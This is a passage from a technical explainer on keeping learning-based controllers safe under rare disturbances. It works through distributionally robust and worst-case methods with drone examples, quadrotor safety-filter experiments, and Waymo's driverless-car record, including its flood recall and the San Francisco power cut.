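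A common ambiguity set contains every Q within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of P-hat:

divergence of Q from P-hat = sum over all d of Q(d) × ln(Q(d) / P-hat(d))

If Q gives positive probability to a disturbance that has zero probability under P-hat, the sum is infinite. Every Q in the set must therefore be absolutely continuous with respect to P-hat, meaning that it gives zero probability wherever P-hat does. If P-hat comes from counting disturbances in a record without severe gusts, every Q in the set gives severe gusts zero probability, however large the radius.

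If we swap P-hat and Q in the formula, each term has P-hat(d) in front, so an unseen disturbance adds nothing to the sum. Giving it probability increases the divergence only by taking probability from the recorded disturbances. If the unseen ones get a total probability m, the divergence is at least −ln(1 − m), which is about m when m is small. A radius of 3/n therefore allows a total of about 3/n, the same figure as the rule of three. For 10,000 flights that is 3 in 10,000, enough to turn the fast route's $10 into a loss of about $20 and make the company choose the cautious route.

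This reversed set limits the total probability of unseen disturbances, but not how extreme they can be. An unseen gust of 200 m/s uses no more of the radius than an equally probable unseen gust of 20 m/s. The designer has to specify separately which disturbances are possible, or the worst distribution will put the probability allowed for unseen disturbances on the most destructive one imaginable.

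A Wasserstein ball takes into account how far apart outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, counted as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such transport costs, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, work for distributions with different supports.

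In the drone record, the largest gust, 17 m/s, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Moving a probability of 2 in 100,000 from that gust to just above 20 m/s gives a distribution only about 0.00002 × 3 = 0.00006 m/s away from the recorded one. A ball of about that radius therefore already contains a distribution in which severe gusts are as common as they really are.

### Choosing the radius

The company cannot know that a radius of 0.00006 m/s is enough, because the calculation uses the true rate of severe gusts. The radius is also far too small to allow for ordinary sampling error. With a standard deviation of 2.58 m/s, the average of 10,000 recorded gusts typically differs from the true average by about 0.026 m/s. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages, so a ball that is likely to contain P needs a radius hundreds of times larger.

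But the worst distribution can then spend the whole radius on severe gusts. The company might also want a guarantee that the ball contains P. If no gust can exceed B, a radius that is large enough with 95% confidence is:

B × √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 10,000 flights and a ceiling of 40 m/s, that is 0.54 m/s. The table shows how common each radius allows severe gusts to be, using the Gaussian fitted to the record for all but the smallest:

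| Radius | Where it comes from | Severe gusts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 m/s | The true rate of severe gusts | 1 flight in 50,000 |
| 0.026 m/s | Typical error in the recorded average | About 1 flight in 240 |
| 0.54 m/s | 95% guarantee with a 40 m/s ceiling | About 1 flight in 16 |

The guaranteed ball allows severe gusts on about 200 times as many flights as the rule of three does, because it protects against every possible error in P-hat at once, including errors in the frequency of breezes. The worst distribution in the ball assigns that whole allowance to severe gusts. The company would correctly choose the cautious route, but it would also pay for protections that are not worth their cost.

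Even this guarantee assumes that the flights are independent, that P does not change and that the ceiling is right. Other guarantees replace the ceiling with an assumption about how quickly the tail thins out. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if a finite radius worked for every distribution, the company could add it to the recorded average and get a valid upper limit on the true average. Bahadur and Savage proved that no method can give such a limit for every distribution. When a disturbance has more than two components, such as wind in three directions, the guaranteed radius shrinks more slowly as data are added.

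Choosing the radius by testing on held-back flights does not solve the problem. If those flights contain no severe gust, the test will favour a radius small enough to permit the fast route.

A Wasserstein ball can also fail when harm grows quickly with the size of a disturbance. If damage is proportional to the square of the gust speed, moving less and less probability further and further raises the expected damage without limit, even though the total movement stays the same. This problem doesn't arise if a crash counts as a fixed amount of harm.

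### Yang's game against the distribution

Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, applies the idea directly to the probability of staying safe. He treats control as a game with an imaginary opponent. At every step the controller chooses an action, and the opponent, who knows that action, chooses the disturbance distribution from the ambiguity set that makes failure most likely. The solution works backwards from the last step:

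chance of staying safe from step t = highest, over actions, of the lowest, over distributions Q, of the expected chance from step t + 1

The chance is zero outside the safe region. Yang proves that, under mild conditions, the best policy needs only the current state and the time step, and it makes no random choices.

His ambiguity set contains every distribution on an assumed support whose mean is close enough to the estimated mean and whose spread is not too much larger than the estimated one. These distributions can include disturbances missing from the record, as long as they lie within the support. The set can also lead to very cautious decisions, because a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.58 m/s, even if both are exactly right, are compatible with gusts of 20 m/s on about 1 flight in 30.

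In simulation, a cooling system had to keep a temperature between 19 and 22°C for 90 minutes by switching on or off every five minutes. The design target was a 95% chance of success. Yang gave a standard controller an estimated distribution with half the true variance, and it let the temperature leave the range in 1,365 of 10,000 runs. The distributionally robust controller did so in 5 runs.

The robust controller easily beat its 95% target, partly because the true distribution was not the worst one in the set. This is strong evidence that the method can cope with a badly estimated spread, but every disturbance in the test lay within the assumed support, and the guarantee does not cover larger ones. The method is also hard to apply to complicated machines, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A drone has about a dozen, compared with one for the cooling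 system.

### Shifting the recorded transitions

Queeney and colleagues designed a method for larger systems. For each state and action, their ambiguity set contains every distribution of the next state within a certain transport cost, called the radius, of the one that produced the training data. Searching all these distributions directly would be impractical, but they prove that, under certain conditions, it is enough to consider shifts of each observed next state whose average transport cost stays within the radius.

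Small neural networks learn which shifts in the state would lower the reward or raise the safety cost the most. Training uses the shifted states only to calculate how good an action is. The system never enters them, so training does not become more dangerous.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged body. They trained each policy in one environment, then tested it after changing the length of the pole, the length of the two-legged body's torso or the density of the four-legged body's torso. One alternative was domain randomisation, which trains on many versions of the simulator. Another was Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty, which Queeney helped to develop. It considers many possible models of the dynamics and gives more weight to the unfavourable ones.

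| Method | Tests within the cost limit | Reward relative to standard | Cost relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary that takes over 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Adversary that takes over 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
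| Domain randomisation, same property as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The perturbations did about as well on safety as the stronger adversary, which interferes with the system's actions during training and caused the highest costs there. Domain randomisation, unlike the perturbations, requires anticipating which property will change. Its two rows show how much this matters, since training on variations in the wrong property was hardly better than standard training.

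However, a policy counts as "safe" here if it is expected to take no more than 100 unsafe steps in 1,000. The tests also changed a property of the body for the whole run, so they provide little evidence about a sudden disturbance that occurs once in thousands of runs.

Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to choose both the radius and how to measure transport cost. In their experiments, the shifts changed each component of the system's movement by about 2% on average and never by more than 4%. Because the changes are percentages, a component that was not moving cannot start to move. The shifts could make a drone flying straight ahead slightly faster or slower, but they could not represent a gust that pushes it sideways.

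## Controlling against every disturbance within a bound

Suppose the delivery company decides that its drones must survive every gust up to 25 m/s. It then has to reject the fast route, where severe gusts cause crashes, even though its record contains no severe gusts. This is worst-case, or robust, control. Because it uses no probabilities, a low estimate of how often severe gusts occur cannot remove them from the calculation. But the decision depends entirely on the bound. If the company sets the bound at 17 m/s, the strongest gust in its record, it can accept the fast route.

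### A game against the disturbance

Control theorists treat the problem as a game, similar to Yang's, between the controller and an imagined adversary. After seeing each action, the adversary picks any disturbance within the bound, whereas Yang's opponent picked a probability distribution. The controller loses if the system ever enters a failure state, such as hitting the ground. A controller that can avoid failure against the best possible adversary can also handle ordinary wind that stays within the bound.

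Let g be the margin to failure at this instant, such as the drone's height above the ground. The value function V is the smallest margin that the controller can guarantee from now on:

V(state) = the smaller of g(state) and the highest, over actions, of the lowest, over disturbances in the bound, of V(next state)

The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. It leaves out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a drone one metre up and falling at 10 m/s can no longer avoid crashing.

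Engineers can combine V with any learned policy through a simple rule:

action = the learned policy's action if V(state) > 0, and the safe action otherwise

The safe action is the one that performs best under the worst disturbance within the bound. The learned policy can take any action inside the safe set, and the safe action overrides it only at the edge.

### Stopping above the ground

Consider a drone that moves only up and down. In calm air, full thrust accelerates it upwards at 6 m/s². The disturbance is a push from the air that changes this acceleration by at most D. The worst thing the adversary can do to a falling drone is to push it down as hard as the bound allows, so the drone brakes at 6 − D. If it is descending at speed v, it needs:

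braking height = v² / (2 × (6 − D))

For a falling drone, V is the height minus the braking height. With D at 2 m/s² and a descent speed of 4 m/s, the braking height is 2 metres. At a height of 3 metres, V is 1 metre and the learned policy stays in control. At 2 metres, V reaches zero and the rule switches to full thrust. In calm air, the drone then stops 0.67 metres above the ground. If the air pushes down at the full 2 m/s², the drone stops just as it reaches the ground.

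The guarantee covers every disturbance up to 2 m/s², however rare, but none larger. If the air accelerates the drone downward at 3 m/s², the drone hits the ground at 2 m/s.

### Where the bound comes from

Designers sometimes take the bound from physics or experience, but they often estimate it from data. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treat the disturbance as an unknown function of the state and fit a Gaussian process to it. For each altitude and speed, this gives an estimated mean and standard deviation, and the bound is the 95% interval:

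bound = mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation

The game then protects the drone against every disturbance in the interval. But the ends of the interval are estimated from a finite record, so the drone can still meet a disturbance worse than the computed "worst case". Even if the Gaussian process is right, there is a 5% chance at any given state that the disturbance lies outside the interval. And if the record contains no example of some kind of disturbance, the interval is not widened to account for it.

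Such a worst case can be mild. The 95% interval of the Gaussian fitted to the gusts in the delivery company's record ends at 11.1 m/s, but at least 100 of the 10,000 recorded flights had stronger gusts.

A wider interval helps when the errors are of a kind already seen. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) simulated a drone avoiding an obstacle while estimating its own position. An adversary chose both the wind and the error in the position estimate. The drone had no collisions in 2,000 runs when the bound on that error was three standard deviations wide, and it collided in 1.55% of runs when the bound was two. With a plain safety filter that intervened later, it collided in 70.8%. Three standard deviations would still be too narrow for the delivery company, because a gust of 20 m/s is 5.4 standard deviations above the mean.

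### The first quadrotor flight

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on small quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors, in a room with a motion-capture system. Their model described only vertical movement:

vertical acceleration = acceleration from the rotors − 9.8 m/s² + a constant + d

They measured how acceleration depends on thrust by putting the drone on a scale. The disturbance d covered everything else. The drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres while reinforcement learning adjusted its controller in flight.

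In the first test, they started the learning process in mid-air with every setting at zero and a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². The drone went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set the rule commanded full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the floor. For a while the two controllers kept taking over from each other, which slowed the learning because data recorded during an override are of little use for judging the learned controller. After about 40 seconds the drone began to climb towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following its intended path, which alternated between heights of 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres.

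The drone never crashed, although its learned policy was useless at first, which is good evidence that the rule protects against a bad policy. The flight did not test whether the rule protects against a bad bound, because the disturbances apparently stayed within ±1.5 m/s².

### Checking the bound in flight

The method includes an online check in case the bound is wrong. After each new measurement, the computer updates the Gaussian process and calculates the probability that the disturbance at the drone's current state lies within the bound. This probability starts at 95%. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the computer switches to the safe action, even if the drone is far from the edge of the safe set.

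Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s², and new measurements shift the estimated disturbance from zero to 1 m/s² without changing its spread. The probability that the disturbance stays within the bound falls to about 83%. If the threshold is 80%, the controller switches to the safe action once the shift reaches about 1.1 m/s², while the estimate is still well inside the bound.

The second flight shows why the check matters. The drone again started with a bound of ±1.5 m/s², but this time it could update the bound in flight. It computed a new bound from the first 10 seconds of data and began to use it about 2 seconds later. Ten seconds of data were too few, and the new safe set was too permissive. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound. The check then triggered the safe action several times and kept the drone from following its path down towards the floor. A third bound,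 computed from the first 20 seconds, gave a safe set between the first two in size. The drone resumed its path, and the check did not intervene again.

### The fan

In the third test, the disturbance really was outside what the designers expected. Fisac and colleagues used a lighter drone and a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², which easily covered their model's errors in normal flight. The drone followed a slow path up and down. At about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor, aimed sideways at the drone and slightly upwards, so the airflow was strongest near the floor. The drone had to use some of its thrust to stay level and in place, which disturbed its vertical movement in a way the model did not include.

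Without the check, the drone flew into the airflow and struck the ground repeatedly, and did so again the next time its path led down. With the check, it detected the mismatch near the floor, withdrew, and stayed out of the area for the rest of the flight.

The comparison shows that a worst-case controller can fail when its bound is wrong, and that monitoring can prevent the failure. But it covers only one kind of disturbance, and detection was fairly easy because the fan's airflow grew stronger as the drone descended, exposing it to a weak disturbance before the dangerous one.

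### Why the check needs a warning

Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe action keeps the drone from failing if the bound holds at every state along one contour of V between the drone and failure. For example, the states from which the drone can guarantee a clearance of exactly half a metre form a contour. If the bound holds at all of them, the safe action will keep the drone from crossing that contour, however wrong the bound is closer to the floor.

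This explains why an early retreat can work. The fan's effect was weaker higher up, so there was probably a contour above the strong airflow where the bound still held. Once the drone has descended past it, there may be none left. Calculating the probability that such a contour exists was too slow to do in flight, so the experiments checked only the drone's present state. That check gives a weaker guarantee, that V will probably not fall at that moment if the drone takes the safe action.

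In the braking example, a drone descending at 4 m/s under a downward push of 3 m/s² must start braking at 2.67 metres instead of 2. The check must therefore detect the extra push at least a sixth of a second before the drone reaches the edge of its supposed safe set.

The theory assumes that the disturbance changes gradually from one state to the next. Suppose it depends only on position and changes by at most 1 m/s² per metre, and the drone moves at 2 m/s. If the disturbance is now 0.5 m/s² inside a constant bound, it will stay inside for at least a quarter of a second. A gust that reaches full strength almost at once breaks this assumption, and so does a collision with a bird. The first unusual measurement may then come too late for the drone to brake. Fisac and colleagues suggest giving recent measurements more weight when conditions change slowly, but this does not help with a sudden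 change.

The safe action also has to work under the new disturbance, even though the computer derived it from the old bound. Climbing was a good response to a fan on the floor, but it would not have worked against a downdraught that exceeded the rotors' thrust.

### Learned adversaries

Engineers usually compute V on a grid of possible states. Like Yang's method, this is practical only for a few state variables. The quadrotor experiments needed only two, altitude and vertical speed. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to choose both the control actions and the disturbances.

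Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, trained a controller, an adversary and an estimate of V together. In a simple braking problem, where the disturbance could cancel half of the control force and so double the stopping distance, the learned safe set closely matched the exact one. They then tested the method on two simulated tasks, a cart balancing a pole and a drone following a circle. Their controller had no safety violations, while two others trained without an adversary had many. Despite this extra caution, it earned about as much reward as the others when there were no disturbances.

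The zero violations were measured against the adversary that the method had trained, with disturbances limited to half the maximum control input. A different adversary might have caused violations. The method also led to considerable violations during training, so Li and colleagues recommend training only in a simulator.

A more recent method makes the adversary harder to outwit. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, trained an adversary against many controllers saved from several training runs. They used it to attack a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, whose state has 36 variables. The adversary could push the robot's torso at any point and in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons. Each version of the controller had 50 trials:

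| Protection | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Override at the edge of the safe set | 38% |
| Earlier, smaller corrections | 100% |

The 38% result shows the risk of the override rule. A controller can safely wait until the edge of the safe set to intervene if V is exact, but here V was a neural network's approximation, and waiting that long left no room for its errors. The version that succeeded limits how quickly V may fall from one step to the next, much like the barrier functions in Cosner and colleagues' drone controller.

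By the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 6% against this adversary. Oh and colleagues describe the bound as part of the operating conditions the robot is designed for. A push of 60 newtons is outside those conditions, so neither the theory nor the tests cover it.

### The price of a wide bound

An engineer who doubts the data can widen the bound, but the safe set then shrinks. For the drone in the braking example:

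| Largest push (D) | Braking height from 4 m/s | Fastest safe descent at a height of 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 1.3 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 2.0 m | 4.0 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 4.0 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 8.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 5.5 m/s² | 16.0 m | 1.4 m/s |
| Above 6 m/s² | Cannot stop | None |

With D above 6 m/s², the adversary can force the drone down from any height, even against full thrust, so the safe set is empty. The game allows the adversary to push down at full strength forever, which real air would not do.

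Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, measured this trade-off. Their robots use a world model, a neural network that learns from camera images to predict the results of actions. The adversary may shift these predictions by a limited amount, which they set using recordings held back from training. On a simulated car whose exact safe set they knew, they also tried half and double that limit:

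| Limit on the adversary | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| As calibrated | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Double | 0.7% | 73.3% |

The car failed in 2.1% of 1,000 simulated drives with the calibrated limit and in 21.8% with a safety filter that had no adversary. Half of the drives would have failed under the worst disturbance. The method also cut failures from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate while the friction varied.

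However, Seo and Bajcsy also penalise the adversary for leading the model into states unlike its training data, because a world model can predict physically impossible events. Without this penalty, the filter classified 75.9% of the car's safe states as unsafe. But a real event that is absent from the training data can look as unfamiliar as an impossible one, so the penalty may exclude both. It makes the controller less conservative partly by removing real disturbances that a worst-case method might otherwise have caught.

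### Narrower bounds and fallback actions

One way to make the controller less conservative is to let the bound vary with the state, so that it is wide only where large disturbances are plausible. The learned bounds in the quadrotor flights varied in this way. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Space to Time* that safety filters trained in advance usually require detailed knowledge of the possible disturbances, which designers rarely have. Their method treats a disturbance that varies from place to place as one that varies over time, so that a drone can use precomputed value functions in unfamiliar wind.

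Another way is to keep updating the bound, as the canyon drone did in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026). The drone updated its value function as it flew through a narrow passage where a fan created a strong wind, and it got through in 9 of 10 attempts. When it assumed calm air, the wind consistently pushed it into the obstacle. This improves on withdrawing from the fan, but the experiment simulated the sensor that reported the wind, so it tested how the drone responds to a known disturbance more than how it discovers one.

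Updating also has limits that designers set in advance. In *LBA-CBF* (2026), a drone compares its latest measurements with 250,000 possible combinations of horizontal forces and adopts the best match. The tests included cutting the rope of a swinging load in mid-flight, so the method is meant for abrupt changes as well as gradual ones. But no combination includes a force above 0.2 newtons in either direction, so a stronger gust would have no correct match. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) likewise states that its method does not handle disturbance settings outside the range used in training.

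A fallback action allows a system to use a fairly narrow bound and retreat when the bound may no longer hold. This is how the drone survived the fan. The delivery company's drones might climb, hover or land. But each can be dangerous in some conditions, and a drone that retreats whenever the air is unusual will deliver few parcels before its battery runs out.

### Bounds in open environments

The quadrotor's designers had to bound a single number, but in traffic the disturbances include the weather, the road and everything that other people do. Liu and Feng note that mathematical methods for guaranteeing safe decisions typically assume a model with bounded errors and noise. They argue that such assumptions are difficult to verify for all the rare events that could matter in driving. They still count these methods among the possible remedies, because the methods can lead to defensive driving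 and so to fewer dangerous situations.

No finite record can prove that a bound will always hold, though a single measurement outside the bound would disprove it. For gusts, the delivery company can add a generous margin and work out what it would lose by doing so. But raising the bound on wind speed does not account for a bird strike or ice on the rotors.

A bound that included everything physically possible would be useless on a road. A child could run out from behind any parked car, and a worst-case controller would have to assume that one will, at the worst moment. A driverless car that had to be safe against this could only crawl past parked cars. Its designers therefore have to leave some possible events out of the bound, usually those they consider too unlikely to plan for. This requires them to judge how probable rare events are, which worst-case control was supposed to make unnecessary.

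## Rare conditions met by deployed driverless cars

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, have driven far enough to give good estimates of how often common crashes happen. In 2025 and 2026 they also met floods and a citywide power cut, and handled some of these events badly.

### The record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety website, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below follow from the differences and percentages it gives:

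| Crashes involving | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo produced the comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The company must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and the human figures come from police records. Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download.

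The reductions are too large to be due to chance. With three serious crashes, a 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

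An average over miles measures how often crashes happen in the mix of conditions the cars meet, but it is a poor guide to any condition that makes up a tiny share of those miles. If 1 mile in 100,000 crossed deep water, or about 2,700 miles of Waymo's total, and the cars had a serious crash once in every hundred of those miles, their crash rate in deep water would be about 47,000 times the human average. Yet this would add only 27 serious crashes, bringing Waymo's total to 30, still about half the human figure.

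The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Before each software release, Waymo uses separate tests and a written safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It says the comparison isn't meant to settle that question.

### A car that slowed down and drove on

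On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). No one was hurt.

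Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not cross. Waymo estimated that all of the recalled vehicles had this defect.

The safety comparison covers five areas and San Antonio is not one of them, so it includes neither the accident nor the city's miles. Even if the accident had happened in Austin or Atlanta, it would not have counted as an injury crash, because the empty car floated away without hurting anyone.

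Press reports disagree about the date of the recall. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives 30 April for the filing, FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* (2026) refers to a letter of 1 May from NHTSA, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* cites an NHTSA report of 6 May. The recall report and the regulator's reply, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), give this sequence:

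| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | The flood; Waymo restricts where and when its cars drive |
| 24 April | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 1 May | Date that NHTSA gives for Waymo's report |
| 6 May | Submission date on the published version of the report |
| 11 May | NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall |

The decision therefore dates from 24 April and the report from 1 May. Waymo may have submitted a revised version on 6 May, which would explain the second date, but neither document confirms this or mentions 30 April.

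### Keeping the cars away from water

The restrictions of 20 April were an interim fix. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This made a car less likely to encounter deep water but did not change how the car would respond if it did. The permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA wrote on 11 May.

This kind of fix works only if the company knows where the water will be. On 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta, and at least one Waymo car stalled with water near its headlights. A local journalist filmed her ride as the car drove through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and five other southern cities, in some cases because more rain was forecast. It told AccuWeather that it was working on further software safeguards.

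San Francisco flooded on 18 November. The city centre received 58.7 mm of rain that day, compared with an average of 66 mm for the whole month, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. It stopped the service around 11 a.m., but by the mayor's count at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car to the right-hand lane. The service resumed the next day.

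At least one of these cars did stop for the water. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A human driver might have steered around the water or turned back. Software trained only to stop more readily would avoid the creek in San Antonio but could cause more blockages like the one on Oak Street.

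### A power cut that affected many cars at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) describes how Waymo's driverless cars handled a large power cut. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

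Smaller power cuts might give no warning of a long queue for remote help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. At 15 requests a minute, almost no car waits. At 40, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, so a car that joins after half an hour waits half an hour. Training on small power cuts, which are near misses of a sort, would not have revealed the queue, because it forms only once requests exceed the workers' capacity.

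Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the cars were also blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also suggests, while making clear that he is speculating, that a poor system for sorting requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

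Risk estimates often treat miles as independent. Waymo's confidence intervals use a Poisson distribution, which assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. This is reasonable for most crashes, but it fails for a disturbance that affects a whole fleet.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars that get stuck only during power cuts. A power cut happens on 1 day in 500 and stops 500 of the cars. That averages one stuck car a day, but the failures come all at once after long quiet periods, like the delivery drones' crashes on storm days.

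A record of 100 days has an 82% chance of containing no such power cut. In that case, the company would have 100,000 days of driving, counting each car separately, without a single stuck car. If it treated those days as independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 stuck cars in 100,000 per day. The true rate is 1 in 1,000, about 33 times higher. More cars would add miles to the record, but it would still cover only 100 days of the city's power supply.

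This does little to weaken Waymo's injury comparison. The roughly 180 injury crashes are spread over five areas, and nearly all involve another road user, so the crashes would have to be very strongly linked to cast doubt on a reduction of 82%. The larger problem is that the comparison includes crashes in which someone drives into a stopped Waymo car, but not the delay to a fire engine stuck behind one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency routes after an earthquake, flood or fire.

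Shared software can also cause several cars to fail at once. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a freeway. This was one of the incidents that led California to ban the company's cars from its freeways in November 2026. By then Waymo had recalled 3,871 vehicles for this fault, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo says the incidents behind the ban caused no collisions or injuries. The ban does not contradict the 82% reduction, because the safety comparison excludes freeways.

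Shared software also has the advantage that a company can change how its whole fleet drives quickly. Waymo applied its interim flood restrictions to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the accident, whereas no one can change the habits of thousands of human drivers that quickly.

### Detected hazards and unseen ones

The evidence doesn't support treating the San Antonio flood as a disturbance missing from the training data. The car detected the water, and Waymo already knew that floods were a hazard. On 25 December 2025 it had paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

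Waymo has not explained why the car drove on. The cause field on the recall form is blank, and neither regulatory document describes the training data or how Waymo optimised the policy. At least three explanations fit the facts. The software may have learned from many shallow puddles, where slowing down is enough, and too few deep floods. Its objective may have been badly chosen, with a reward that put too much weight on the danger of being hit from behind after stopping on a fast road. Or an engineer may have written a rule with the wrong threshold, in which case the failure need not involve a learned distribution.

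The power cut more closely matches the problem of extrapolating beyond a record, since Waymo relied on a procedure that had worked in smaller outages. But the system for handling requests to remote staff is what broke down. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars themselves could usually handle a dark traffic light.

### Simulated floods

Waymo tries to prepare for events its cars have never met. In February 2026, about two months before the San Antonio flood, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces artificial camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo claims that this broader training lets the model simulate situations "never directly observed by our fleet", such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. One of its examples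 is a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

These are the company's own claims, and the announcement doesn't include measurements of how much the simulations improve driving or state whether the software on the road in April had been trained on simulated floods. Even if it had, realistic images might not have been enough, because the San Antonio car detected the water but made the wrong decision. To learn the right one, it would need a simulator that calculates when water is deep or fast enough to carry a car away, or at least one that heavily penalises driving into it. Waymo describes how realistic the images and distance measurements are but doesn't mention the force of the water.

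### Stopping the service as a fallback

A defender of Waymo could say that the system as a whole worked. The flood in San Antonio injured no one, the company restricted its fleet the same day, and its cars remained far safer on average than human drivers. Before the next big storm in San Francisco, Waymo paused its service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, while the mayor was asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel. The company wrote that "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

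This is a strong argument. Staying parked is a sensible fallback for a taxi company, much as climbing away from the fan was for the quadrotor. A safety policy also doesn't have to handle floods if it reliably keeps the cars out of them.

Pausing service in bad weather affects the comparison with human drivers, because Waymo's cars avoid some of the worst conditions while people keep driving in them. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for individual storms. The effect is probably small. If people drove 2% of their miles in weather that would make Waymo pause, and crashed three times as often per mile in it, leaving those miles out would lower the human crash rate by only about 4%.

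The fallback's main weakness is that it depends on advance warning. On 18 November Waymo had a forecast and had already cut its fleet, but cars still got stuck. A power cut or an earthquake may come without a forecast, while hundreds of cars are carrying passengers. During the December power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. To park, a car needs a free space at the kerb, a road that other stopped cars haven't blocked and, if it can't get there unaided, a working connection to someone who can help.
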